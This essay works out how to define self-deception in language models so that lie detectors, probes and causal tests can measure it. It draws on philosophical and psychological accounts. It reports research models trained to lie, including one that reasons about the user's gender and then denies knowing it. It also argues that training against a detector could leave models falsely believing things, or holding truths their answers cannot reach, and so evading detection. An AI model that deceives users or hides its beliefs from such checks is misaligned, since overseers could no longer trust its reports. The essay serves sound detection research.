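# Defining self-deception in neural networks so that a lie detector could test for it

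## What a lie detector looks for and why self-deception is a difficulty

A lie detector for a language model looks for a mismatch between what the model says and what it believes. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It consists of a neural network, a large set of simple numerical units adjusted by training. Researchers want lie detectors because a capable model might conceal what it knows, or what it is trying to do, from the people who test it. In people, self-deception blurs the mismatch between statement and belief. For example, the owner of a failing shop may quietly start selling the furniture and still say, with apparent sincerity, that trade will pick up. If something similar can happen in a neural network, a detector could pass a false answer as honest, or call an answer a lie when it is something else.

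Suppose four models are each asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and each answers "Sydney". The mistaken model gives this answer because its training text mentioned Sydney far more often, and nothing inside the model connects Canberra with Australia's government. The lying model has the right answer but gives the wrong one because it was instructed to mislead the user. The divided model also has the right answer, and uses it to book a flight to Canberra when a user wants to visit the Australian parliament, but the computations that answer the direct question do not draw on that information. The converted model once had the right answer, but its developers trained it to believe the wrong one, so it would now book the same user a flight to Sydney.

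These cases are invented, but people who build lie detectors run into versions of them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) consider a model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce the words as a reflex, with no internal sense of asserting anything false. This matters in practice because testing a detector requires real lies, and researchers often get them from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show some behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found limited evidence that the models hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about.

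### Activations, probes and reports

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how a language model processes text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of computations, called layers, then revises these lists. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" comes to include information about the "New" before it. The numbers at these intermediate stages are the model's activations. Finally, the model converts the last layer's list for the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

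Because the final step predicts the next word from a single list of numbers, anything the network has computed elsewhere affects that word only if the layers carry it into that list. A network could compute at some layer and token that Canberra is Australia's capital and still write "Sydney", without the first affecting the second. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out the divided model, but experiments would have to show whether training ever produces one.

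A report is what the model says when asked about a proposition, as opposed to what it does with that proposition. The answer "Sydney" is a report, while the booking to Canberra is an action that depends on the same fact. The report pathway is the set of computations in the network that produce the report.

Researchers use probes to look beyond what a model reports. A probe is a small, separate classifier that learns to detect some property from the model's activations. The researcher feeds the model many sentences whose properties she already knows, records the activations, and trains the probe to sort them by property. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentences, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Probes and related methods have worked fairly well outside the study of belief, recovering grammatical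 features, such as whether a word is plural, and the state of the board in the game Othello.

Many recent models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer, and this text can be candid. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to assume that its user is female and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, the model reasoned that the user is female and chose the feminine endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny it, then told the user it had no such information. The transcripts show the model stating a belief, using it and denying that it has it, which is about as clear a case of lying as one could find in a network. However, the researchers had trained the model on transcripts containing this kind of reasoning, and they caution that the text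 may not faithfully reflect the underlying computation.

### Lies, and the methods for catching them

A lie is an assertion of something that one believes to be false. Cooney and colleagues use nearly the same definition, adding that the statement must in fact be false. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, although everyday usage typically does. Cooney and colleagues also require the model to hold the belief in the same context as the assertion, so that there is a signal of lying that a detector could pick up. Some earlier researchers counted a model as lying if it held the contrary belief in any context. The divided model lies by that looser definition, since it clearly has Canberra available when it books flights. It does not lie by the stricter one, or at least nobody has shown that it does, so its false answer needs another name.

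*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This avoids the issue by leaving out the system's own beliefs. The definition is sensible for limiting harm but of little use for telling the lying model from the divided or the converted one, since all three can leave a user with the same false belief and serve the same outcome.

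Cooney and colleagues compare three kinds of lie detector. A judge is a second language model that reads the conversation, including the chain of thought, and rates how confident it is that the first model lied. A lie probe checks the first model's activations for signs of lying, either as the model answers or as it responds to a follow-up such as "did you lie in the last message?" For a classifier on follow-up questions, the model is asked fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer, and the classifier uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to infer whether the model had just lied.

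Researchers train the lie probes and the classifier on models instructed to lie about facts that the models can otherwise state correctly. These detectors learn whatever separates such lies from honest answers, and the training data can't show whether the divided model's answer shares that feature. A truth probe instead reads whether the model represents a given sentence as true, and the researcher compares that reading with the model's report. A good truth probe would show that the divided model represents Canberra as the capital. Because the model reports "Sydney", the researcher would conclude that it lied, although by the stricter definition it did not. The converted model would pass because its report and its belief agree.

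### What "belief" can mean in a network

This depends on the word "belief", and some researchers doubt that it applies to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Shanahan's view that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured reproductive success in humans, yet people track the truth in at least some domains as a by-product. A network could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. The working definition of belief here is an internal state that tracks whether a proposition is true and that the model uses across tasks. This definition does not imply that the model is conscious.

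With people, there is a neat way to get at such states from outside. Pay a forecaster who announces the probability x the sum 1 − (1 − x)² if the event happens, and 1 − x² if it does not. If she privately gives the event probability q, her expected payment is

q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²).

The derivative with respect to x is 2(q − x), which is zero when x = q, so she does best by announcing exactly what she believes. A language model cannot collect the payment, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money if it could. In 2024 they also doubted that anyone could recover stable beliefs from the behaviour of systems that did little except emit text. (Two years later, Cooney and colleagues counted the behaviour of models acting as agents as possible evidence for belief.) But researchers can inspect and alter every number inside a network, which nobody can do with a brain.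 Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for belief inside the network, and propose four standards that an internal representation should meet, each a matter of degree.

Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the representation be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that sorted true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the test statements contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes were detecting a property that correlated with truth in one set of statements.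 Many properties can do so, such as being widely believed in the West or being easy to check online.

Coherence requires that the readings fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve the negation, and a paraphrase should get the same reading as the original. The same method should work on compounds such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which sentences are true, but many structures other than belief are also coherent.

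Uniformity requires that the representation can be decoded the same way across subjects, so that a probe that works for cities also works for numbers. The evidence here is somewhat discouraging, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as the most pragmatic of their standards and expect it to become easier to satisfy as methods improve.

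The remaining standard, use, requires the model to draw on the representation in the way a belief would be used when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. After it picks the umbrella, a researcher changes its activations to shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now picks the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation influenced its choice.

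Much of the confusion about self-deception in neural networks comes from treating information that is present in a network as information the network uses. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information. Harding, whose criteria for linguistic representations Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, separates this from the further claim that the model uses the pattern to perform its task. Because a probe is trained separately, it can pick up a regularity that no later layer uses. Decoding "Canberra" from the activations of a model that answers "Sydney" therefore does not show that the model believes Australia's capital is Canberra, let alone that it is hiding the fact.

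Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly because it lets an interpreter see the model as viewing the world in roughly one way. A self-deceived system doesn't view the world in one way, so applying their standards to the whole network might lead us to conclude that it has no beliefs. A more workable approach is to apply the standards to each candidate representation separately, testing whether the state that guides the bookings is coherent across paraphrases and tasks, and whether the state behind the answers is too. If only the first is coherent, the second looks more like the reflex Cooney and colleagues describe than like a belief.

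### Trivers's hypothesis

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers told Cook, in *The Hidden Logic of Deception*, that he had wondered why natural selection would build good organs of perception and then distort the information on its way to the conscious mind. His explanation of human self-deception was that deception succeeds only when nobody detects it, so a distortion that makes other people easier to fool could benefit the deceiver. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) developed this idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, arguing that a person who does not consciously know the truth does not give off the cues that a conscious liar does. Self-deception also spares the mental effort of keeping up a lie and may reduce the punishment if the deception is discovered. To explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived, they point to dissociations between mental processes,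 for example between conscious and unconscious memories.

*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (Lamba and Nityananda, 2014) calls the theory controversial, but its own test supports it. Observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones, which shows that a wrong estimate of oneself can spread to others. *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* (Pinker, 2011) argues that self-deception requires both an accurate and an inaccurate representation. If so, the result does not quite show self-deception. Not everyone accepts this requirement, and *Reflections on self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) responds to commentators who asked, among other questions, whether both representations are necessary.

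Pinker also holds that self-deception is adaptive only when there is an audience that detects deception. A lie detector for language models is such an audience. A human listener has only words, face and voice to judge by, so a self-deceiver need only keep the truth away from whatever controls those. An observer who can read activations may find the accurate representation wherever it sits, provided they know where to look and what the rest of the network does with it. The divided model is therefore only partly hidden from such an observer. The converted model is better hidden, because it has no contrary belief left to find. If developers trained a model and penalised every answer that a detector flagged, the model could avoid the penalty by becoming honest, but also by becoming divided or converted.

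This is an inference from a theory about people, and Cooney and colleagues did not test it, since they trained no models against their detectors. Harnad (2011) asked why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves in order to misinform others, an objection that applies with some force to networks. He argued that consciousness is what needs explaining, and that without it there would be no puzzle about self-deception. His objection is a reason not to apply the whole human account to networks. I think the argument about selection survives only in a narrower form, which is that a process that removes detectable falsehoods will tend to leave undetectable ones, whether or not the system is conscious.

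Park and colleagues had already applied the term "self-deception" to language models in 2023. They describe it as motivated reasoning that shields an agent from unpleasant truths, and suggest that it may have begun to emerge in unfaithful reasoning, where a chain of thought misrepresents what led to the answer. Their evidence comes from experiments by Turpin and colleagues. In one, the correct option in every worked example in the prompt was (a), and the model then produced convoluted arguments for choosing (a) on a new question. In another, the model read about two people of different race and gender, one fidgeting and the other asking about prices, and had to say who was trying to buy drugs. Its guesses followed race and gender, but it cited the people's behaviour in its explanations.

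These experiments show that the explanation left out a real cause of the answer, but not that the network held a correct account of that cause anywhere, or that a motive kept the account out of the explanation. A model with no information about its own workings would produce the same text, and a model that was lying about them might too. Park and colleagues rightly say only that the behaviour is possibly analogous to self-deception and implicit bias in humans, but the analogy doesn't identify anything a detector could measure.

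### What an operational definition has to do

An operational definition specifies the measurements that decide whether a term applies. A definition of self-deception needs measurements that distinguish it from lying, error and sincere belief. The four models give the same answer to the question about Australia, so those measurements have to be of something other than the answer.

| Model | Does the network hold the right answer? | Do other tasks use it? | Does the false report depend on it? |
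|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | No | No | No |
| Lying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divided | Yes | Yes | No |
| Converted | Perhaps as an unused trace | No | No |

The lying model's last entry reflects that a liar needs the truth to steer away from it. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note that a model that aims to deceive will do so better with more true beliefs. The lying and divided models therefore differ in whether changing the internal representation of the capital would change the answer. The mistaken and converted models are harder to separate. A probe might still detect some trace of Canberra in the converted model, but if the model doesn't use that trace in any task, it is information and not belief. The real difference between these two models is how each acquired its error, which a snapshot of the finished network may not show.

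Such a table is hard to fill in for a real model, partly because different beliefs can produce identical behaviour. Cooney and colleagues also point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect in at least some setting. They sort the available evidence into what a model does, what its internals contain and how its makers instilled the belief, and they do not claim that any one technique is enough.

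Three definitions of self-deception are candidates. The access definition applies when the network holds and uses information that its report pathway cannot access. The divergence definition applies when the belief that guides the model's decisions persistently differs from the belief it sincerely reports. The motivated-distortion definition applies when an incentive or a trained preference, rather than the evidence, has caused a false belief. The divided model, as described, meets the access definition. It meets the divergence definition only if "Sydney" expresses something it believes and isn't just text that its report pathway outputs. Whether the converted model meets the motivated-distortion definition depends on its training. A reward for saying "Sydney" would count as an incentive, but documents containing the claim that Sydney is the capital would count as evidence, even though they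 are misleading.

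## Criteria from philosophy and psychology

Each of these three definitions keeps part of an older account of self-deception in people. On the traditional model, people deceive themselves the way a liar deceives someone else. They know that a claim is false and intentionally get themselves to believe it. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, traces this model to the assumptions that a deceiver must know or correctly believe that the claim is false and that deceiving is always intentional. Both assumptions seem reasonable when one person deceives another, but each leads to a paradox when people deceive themselves.

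In Mele's example, Sam has believed for years, on good evidence, that his wife Sally would never have an affair. Lately Sally has been coming home late about two nights a week and often finds excuses to go out alone after dinner. A close friend tells Sam that someone saw her at a theatre and a bar with a Mr Jones. Sam still believes that she would never have an affair, and he is wrong.

On the traditional model, Sam believes that Sally is having an affair and also believes that she is not. This is the static paradox, since it concerns his state of mind at one moment. Mele allows readers to treat "believes" as shorthand for a degree of belief above 0.5. If Sam's degrees of belief behave like probabilities, then

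P(affair) + P(no affair) = 1,

so they cannot both be above 0.5. Sam could still have two beliefs that he never puts together, but he would then need two separate sets of probabilities, and something would have to keep them apart.

The dynamic paradox concerns how Sam gets into this state. He must know what he is doing to carry out a plan to deceive himself, but the plan can work only if he doesn't know. A minority of philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible. Most instead reject or weaken part of the traditional model, and their choice affects what a test for self-deception would have to find.

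### Dividing the deceiver from the deceived

One solution is to keep both beliefs and the intention but put a barrier between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes barriers of several strengths. In the strongest version, the deceiving part of the mind has its own beliefs, desires and intentions, almost like a second person. Donald Davidson's version requires only a boundary between the conflicting attitudes. The boundary would separate Sam's belief that Sally is having an affair from his belief that she isn't, but the first belief would still motivate him to convince himself of the second. Davidson's version needs the true belief because Sam would hardly have a reason to deceive himself without it.

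An obvious objection is that Davidson invented the boundary to solve the puzzle. Even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional tend to agree that they should rely only on divisions already needed to explain ordinary behaviour. In a commentary on Mele's article, Bermúdez replied that such divisions are ordinary, because people can search only part of their memory at a time and so never check all their beliefs against one another. Sam could sincerely say that Sally is faithful while a contrary belief played no part in his reasoning. This shows that the two beliefs could coexist, but not that people like Sam have both. Mele accepts that someone could hold both, but he ended his article by challenging readers to produce a convincing case, and after reading the commentaries he concluded that nobody had.

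Other defenders of the traditional model separate the deceiver from the deceived in time. Mele describes Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day. Ike knows this is false but expects to forget. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. This involves no paradox because Ike no longer knows the entry is false by the time he believes it.

However, few self-deceivers do anything like this. Sam would have to plant evidence of Sally's fidelity and wait until he forgot having planted it, but he actually explains away signs of her infidelity as they appear. Defenders reply that forgetting isn't essential. An atheist might decide to acquire a belief in God because it seemed the safer bet, succeed, and later remember the decision as God's way of leading him to the truth. This example doesn't address how unusual such projects are. Audi, another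 of Mele's commentators, calls Ike's case self-caused deception rather than self-deception, since Ike ends up in the same condition as anyone who trusts a misleading document. The converted model is in a similar position, except that its developers planted the entry.

### Mele's account: a biased belief and nothing hidden

Mele drops both the intention and the true belief. He argues that a desire can bias how people handle evidence without their intending or noticing it, and he cites an experiment that Kunda published in 1987. In it, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease whose advanced stages were linked to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light consumers.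 In a version that described the hazards as modest, women who were heavy consumers were no less convinced than the others.

Since everyone read the same evidence, the threat to their own health is the likeliest reason that these women doubted it. Nothing suggests that they first accepted the article and then talked themselves out of it. Mele thinks most self-deception works in this way, and he lists conditions that are together sufficient for acquiring a belief through self-deception. He published the first four in 1997 and had added the last two by 2012, partly to answer critics:

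1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases the way the person treats data that bear on the belief, or seem to.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and not through some fluke.
4. The data that the person has at the time support the opposite conclusion better.
5. The person consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false.
6. The person reaches the belief by reflective, critical reasoning, and wrongly takes that reasoning to be properly directed.

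Sam keeps an old belief rather than acquiring a new one, but Mele explains his case in the same way. Sam reasons that Sally would hide an affair, so her public outings with Jones suggest she is faithful. He asks her for an explanation and accepts it. He may even investigate, and find the reassuring evidence while missing more obvious signs of an affair. He doesn't have to believe at any point that she is unfaithful.

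A converted model that learned its error from misleading documents does not meet these conditions, because its data favoured the false belief. But Mele doesn't regard the fourth condition as necessary. A person can gather evidence so selectively that it favours the false belief, and Mele would still call that person self-deceived.

Critics object that this merely describes wishful thinking. Mele replies that self-deceivers have stronger evidence against their belief than wishful thinkers do. This makes the distinction a matter of degree, which seems acceptable, but a test must then establish what evidence the believer had as well as what they concluded.

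Bermúdez raised a different problem. People strongly want many things to be true without coming to believe them, so desire alone cannot explain why bias appears in some cases and not others. He thinks that an intention to acquire the belief makes the difference. Mele instead points to what the person would lose by being wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and doesn't want to learn that exploited farmers produce it. He would hate to give up the chocolate for no good reason, so he demands strong evidence before he believes the bad news. If Josh worked for a fair-trade organisation, wrongly trusting the producer could destroy his credibility, and the same desire would bias him less. Mele adds that appealing to an intention leaves a similar question unanswered, because someone then has to explain why the intention forms in some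 cases and not others. This seems right, though Mele doesn't claim to know exactly when a desire will distort a belief. Similarly, finding that a network has an incentive to hold a false belief would not show that the incentive had produced one.

### When words and actions disagree

Mele's account least fits people whose behaviour contradicts what they say. Suppose Sam assures his friends that Sally is faithful but checks her phone every night. Audi thinks this tension is the mark of self-deception, and that a self-deceiver sincerely affirms the false claim while knowing at some level that it is false.

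Bach, also commenting on Mele, explains the tension by distinguishing two things a belief ordinarily does. It comes to mind when it is relevant, so someone who believes that the capital of Kentucky is Frankfort will think of Frankfort when the question comes up. It can also guide reasoning without coming to mind, as when someone hunting for their glasses doesn't look in the refrigerator. In self-deception, Bach argues, a person resists the unwelcome thought but may continue to act on it. The divided model shows a similar split, but Bach's self-deceivers have to keep pushing the thought away because the truth could come to mind at any time. The divided model may not need any such suppression, since its report pathway might lack a connection to the information.

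Mele answers that a suspicion is enough to explain the tension. Some invented numbers show why. Say that checking the phone costs Sam 2 units of trouble, and that discovering an affair early would be worth 10 units to him. He does better to check whenever

10 × P(affair) > 2,

which means whenever he thinks the probability of an affair is above 0.2. If Sam is 70 per cent confident that Sally is faithful, he believes that she is faithful, and it still makes sense for him to check her phone. His checking is therefore poor evidence that he believes in the affair. Better evidence would be a choice that pays only if an affair is more likely than not, such as accepting an even-money bet that there is one.

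Funkhouser and Fernández accept that self-deceived people's words and actions conflict, and argue that these people are mistaken about themselves. On their view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, Sam believes that Sally is having an affair and acts accordingly. He also believes that he believes she is faithful, and his sincere assurances express this second belief. The two beliefs do not contradict each other because one is about Sally and the other is about Sam, so the static paradox does not arise.

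Lynch, among others, objects that on this view Sam isn't deceived about Sally and is merely avoiding the subject. Defenders can reply that he is deceived about himself, and Funkhouser suggests that the dispute is partly over which cases to treat as typical. Mele also asks why we should think that someone who sincerely affirms a claim doesn't believe it to some degree. This seems hard to settle for a person like Sam without an independent way of measuring his beliefs.

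If Funkhouser and Fernández are right about Sam, he asserts something that he believes to be false, which meets the definition of a lie. A detector that correctly read his belief about Sally would therefore classify him as a liar, just as a truth probe would classify the divided model as one. Yet Sam is sincere, because he doesn't know that he believes his assertion to be false.

### The voice-recognition experiments

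Psychologists have tried to measure self-deception in people with a method that resembles lie detection. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) proposed four criteria that they considered necessary and sufficient. A self-deceiver must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

In Gur and Sackeim's first experiment, 60 undergraduates tried to identify recorded voices, some of which were their own. The researchers used a person's answer to measure one belief. To measure the other, they used bodily responses that accompany voice recognition, especially changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, which depends on sweat. They recorded these responses while people answered, which addressed the requirement that both beliefs be present at once. When people misidentified a voice, the researchers found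 signs that those people had identified it correctly at some level of processing. Both open and unobtrusive checks indicated that people did not know they had made mistakes.

The evidence for a motive in this experiment was only correlational, so Gur and Sackeim ran a second one with another 60 undergraduates. Before the voice task, they arranged for some people to succeed and others to fail. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voices, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's voices. Gur and Sackeim had predicted this pattern because they thought people avoid their own voice when they feel bad about themselves. They concluded that some of the mistakes were self-deception.

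Douglas and Gibbins challenged this in 1983 after running the experiment with the voices of acquaintances. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) reports almost exactly the same results when the voice was not the listener's own. People presumably have no general motive to avoid recognising their acquaintances, so the mismatch between answers and skin responses appears even where self-deception is an unlikely explanation.

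Mele adds that the skin response may register only that a voice is familiar, and someone can believe without contradiction that a voice is familiar and that it isn't their own. Or the body may react to signals too weak to produce any belief. The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein tested on negated sentences failed in a similar way.

Sackeim and Gur replied that this objection contained a logical error and misrepresented their position. They argued that their case rested on the studies in which they had varied people's motives as well as on the mismatch. This is fair, because motive was always a separate criterion. But Gibbins and Douglas offered other explanations of those studies and concluded that the burden of proof remained with Sackeim and Gur.

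Alternatively, failure might make people less ready to answer "that's me" to any voice, and success might make them more ready. People would then make more mistakes about their own voice after failure and more mistakes about other people's voices after success, provided that those latter mistakes were claims that someone else's voice was their own. Motives would have affected people's answers without anyone having to hold contradictory beliefs.

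In a 1997 commentary on Mele's article, Sackeim and Gur objected that his doubts about bodily measures conflicted with decades of research on lie detection and could make hidden beliefs untestable. Mele answered that bodily responses can be evidence of belief, but that these particular responses were not good enough evidence. Sackeim had conceded in 1988 that it was unclear whether they demonstrated belief. Sackeim and Gur also asked how people could avoid threatening information without first recognising that it was threatening. Mele thinks evidence of an affair can upset Sam before he has concluded that it outweighs the evidence against one.

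PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a more recent experiment that leaves a similar doubt. Skin conductance was high when people deceived others and low when they told the truth. When people were uncertain how well they had performed, their skin conductance fell in between, which the researchers took as a sign of unconscious deception. But uncertainty could itself be mildly stressful, so an intermediate reading doesn't show that people had hidden knowledge of the truth.

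Trivers suggests that self-deception hides the bodily signs of lying, but Mele points out that an unconscious true belief might still produce them. A self-deceiver who no longer held the true belief would not produce signs of lying in this way.

### The cold-water experiment

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, looked for self-deception in people's behavior. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), their 38 undergraduates thought the study was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics. Each student held a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear, exercised, and then repeated the cold-water test. Between the two trials, the researchers told some students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. The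 students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told indicated a long life. They behaved as if the sign were worth producing, even though keeping an arm in cold water can't give anyone a healthier heart.

Most of them denied having tried to change their result. According to Dinámicas Grupales, a website that summarises the experiment second-hand, nine admitted trying, and 60 per cent of those who denied it believed they had the healthier type of heart, compared with 20 per cent of those who admitted it. The Stanford University News Service reports the same pattern without figures and quotes Tversky as saying that the denial was essential to drawing the comforting conclusion.

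If the remaining 29 students all denied trying, these percentages are about 17 of 29 and 2 of 9. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in eight. The link between denying the attempt and trusting the diagnosis is much less secure than the main result, the shift in tolerance.

Quattrone and Tversky adopted Gur and Sackeim's criteria and argued that many of the students believed they had not tried to shift their tolerance, while also believing, without being aware of it, that they had. Mele accepts that the students tried and that most of the denials were sincere, but sees no need for the second belief. The students wanted healthy hearts and thought a shift would be a good sign, and this could have affected how long they kept an arm in the water even if they formed no belief about what they were doing. Mele compares them to Ann, who enrols in law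 school because she wants her parents' love but believes she simply wants to be a lawyer. Ann is wrong about her motive and has no unconscious correct belief about it.

Mele still allows that the students deceived themselves, since a motive may have caused their false belief that they had not tried. He also accepts Quattrone and Tversky's suggestion that the denial survived because most people think heart responses and pain thresholds are beyond voluntary control, which makes it easy to believe that one did nothing on purpose. In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) developed the related hypothesis that such self-deception needs enough imprecision for people to regard something they did as something they merely observed. They tested it in four experiments on tracking dots.

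The experiment therefore leaves open whether the students had a true belief about their own efforts. Tversky later moved away from the idea of two contradictory beliefs and toward a view close to the access definition. According to the Stanford University News Service, he described self-deception as more like a failure to transmit information, and compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know.

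### The criteria applied to networks

A network's activations can stand in for the skin response, but Douglas and Gibbins's objection still applies. An activation reading that conflicts with the model's answer is not enough to establish a second belief. "Unaware" also needs a substitute, because nobody knows whether the word applies to a network. The natural substitute is that the pathway producing the model's reports cannot use the information. For motive, Kunda's experiment is a better guide than the voice studies, because everyone in it had the same evidence and only some people had a reason to reject it.

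Philosophers also disagree about whether self-deception depends on the past. Audi holds that it doesn't, so a perfect replica of a self-deceived person would be self-deceived from the moment of its creation. Mele's conditions concern how the person acquired the belief, so the replica would not meet them. Developers can make exact copies of a neural network. In principle, researchers could determine whether a copy meets the access or divergence definition by measuring the copy alone. The motivated-distortion definition depends on what caused the belief, so they would need to know how the original was trained, or to train comparable networks with and without the incentive.

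| Criterion | What would count as meeting it in a network | Which definition keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Two beliefs | Two internal states represent the same proposition, one as true and one as false. Each stays coherent across paraphrases, and the model uses each across several tasks. | Divergence. Access needs only the accurate information, because the false report may not express a belief. |
| Simultaneity | Both states are present in the same version of the model and in the same context, including when it answers the question. | Divergence. Access requires only that the accurate information be present when the model answers. |
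| Unawareness | Changing the state that carries the accurate information changes the model's decisions but not its answers to direct questions, however the researcher words them. | Access. Divergence requires a sincere report but does not say why the other belief fails to affect it. |
| Motive | Networks trained on the same evidence, with and without an incentive to hold the false belief, end up with different beliefs and not just different answers. | Motivated-distortion. |
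| False belief about oneself | The model has an internal state that misrepresents its own belief, and changing this state changes what it says it believes. | None requires it. Under divergence, it is one possible explanation of how the report can be sincere. |

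## First definition: information that does not reach the report

Tversky's comparison with a company whose departments don't share information fits the access definition fairly well. Suppose a model answers falsely when someone asks it about a proposition p. By this definition, the model is self-deceived about p if three conditions hold:

1. A researcher can decode the truth about p from the network's activations.
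2. The internal state that carries this truth affects some of the model's behaviour.
3. The report pathway cannot draw on this truth, either from that state or from another copy elsewhere in the network.

This wording and the causal test that goes with it are original to this text. Each study discussed below is relevant to part of the definition, but the researchers ran them for other purposes.

A probe can establish only the first condition. The other two concern causes, so a researcher has to test them by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect.

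### The causal test

Let z be the internal state that carries the truth about p. For the divided model, z = 1 when this state represents Canberra as Australia's capital, and z = 0 when it represents Sydney. The notation do(z=1) means that a researcher forces the state to that value, for instance by copying in activations from another prompt, while the text that the model reads stays the same. She repeats this over many prompts and computes two differences:

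effect on choices = E[choice | do(z=1)] − E[choice | do(z=0)]

effect on reports = E[report | do(z=1)] − E[report | do(z=0)]

Here E is an average. A choice counts as 1 if the model books a flight to Canberra, a report counts as 1 if it answers "Canberra", and each counts as 0 otherwise. In an invented example, the model books Canberra 95 per cent of the time when z is 1 and 5 per cent when z is 0, so the effect of z on choices is 0.90. It answers "Canberra" 2 per cent of the time when z is 1 and 1 per cent when z is 0, so the effect on reports is 0.01. Together, these effects suggest that the report pathway has no access to z.

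Some liars would produce the same combination. For example, Cooney and colleagues' model denies knowing its user's gender. Switching its internal representation of the user from female to male would presumably change the endings in its French translations, but not its denial. Unlike a liar that makes up a wrong answer each time, a liar that always gives the same denial doesn't have to avoid the true answer, so its reports can be as independent of z as the divided model's.

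The researcher therefore has to repeat the test under conditions that encourage the model to answer honestly. She might remove the instruction to deceive, tell the model that the user needs an honest answer, or ask in a setting unlike those where it learned to lie.

| Model | Effect on choices | Effect on reports, usual setting | Effect on reports, reason to be candid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Large | Large | Large |
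| Liar that makes up a wrong answer each time | Large | Large, but reversed | Large |
| Liar with a fixed denial | Large | Near zero | Large |
| Divided | Large | Near zero | Near zero |
| Mistaken, with an unused trace of the truth | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

A liar that kept up its denial in every setting would still look like the divided model. If the model writes a chain of thought, the researcher can also check whether changing z changes the reasoning text. In Cooney and colleagues' model it probably would, since the user's gender appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

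### Why probes and answers disagree

Most of the early evidence is about whether the truth can be decoded from a model when its answer is false. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of two language models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with the readings of probes on the same models. In the paper's illustration, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the probe gives a 0.9 probability that "yes" is wrong. Some earlier researchers had compared such mismatches to deception, as if the model knew the truth and said something else.

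Liu and colleagues sort the mismatches by how confident the model and the probe are. In confabulation, the model gives a confident wrong answer and the probe has low confidence. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe do well on different questions. They reserve the word "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. They do not claim that the model intends anything.

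Only one of the three sets of questions, a collection of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, produced many cases of this last kind, and the probe also made many errors on it. GPT-J's own answers on that set were right 50.4 per cent of the time, close to chance, while the probe was right 71.0 per cent of the time. On a set of science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1 per cent of the time and the probe 88.6 per cent. Combining GPT-J's answers with the probe's raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5 per cent, so GPT-J's answers contained some information that the probe's did not.

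The comparison also favoured the probe, which had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three sets. They had also used only one prompt wording per experiment, and thought that better wordings would probably change the pattern, especially for the crowdworkers' claims. The model may often have failed to report information because it hadn't learned what kind of answer the question called for.

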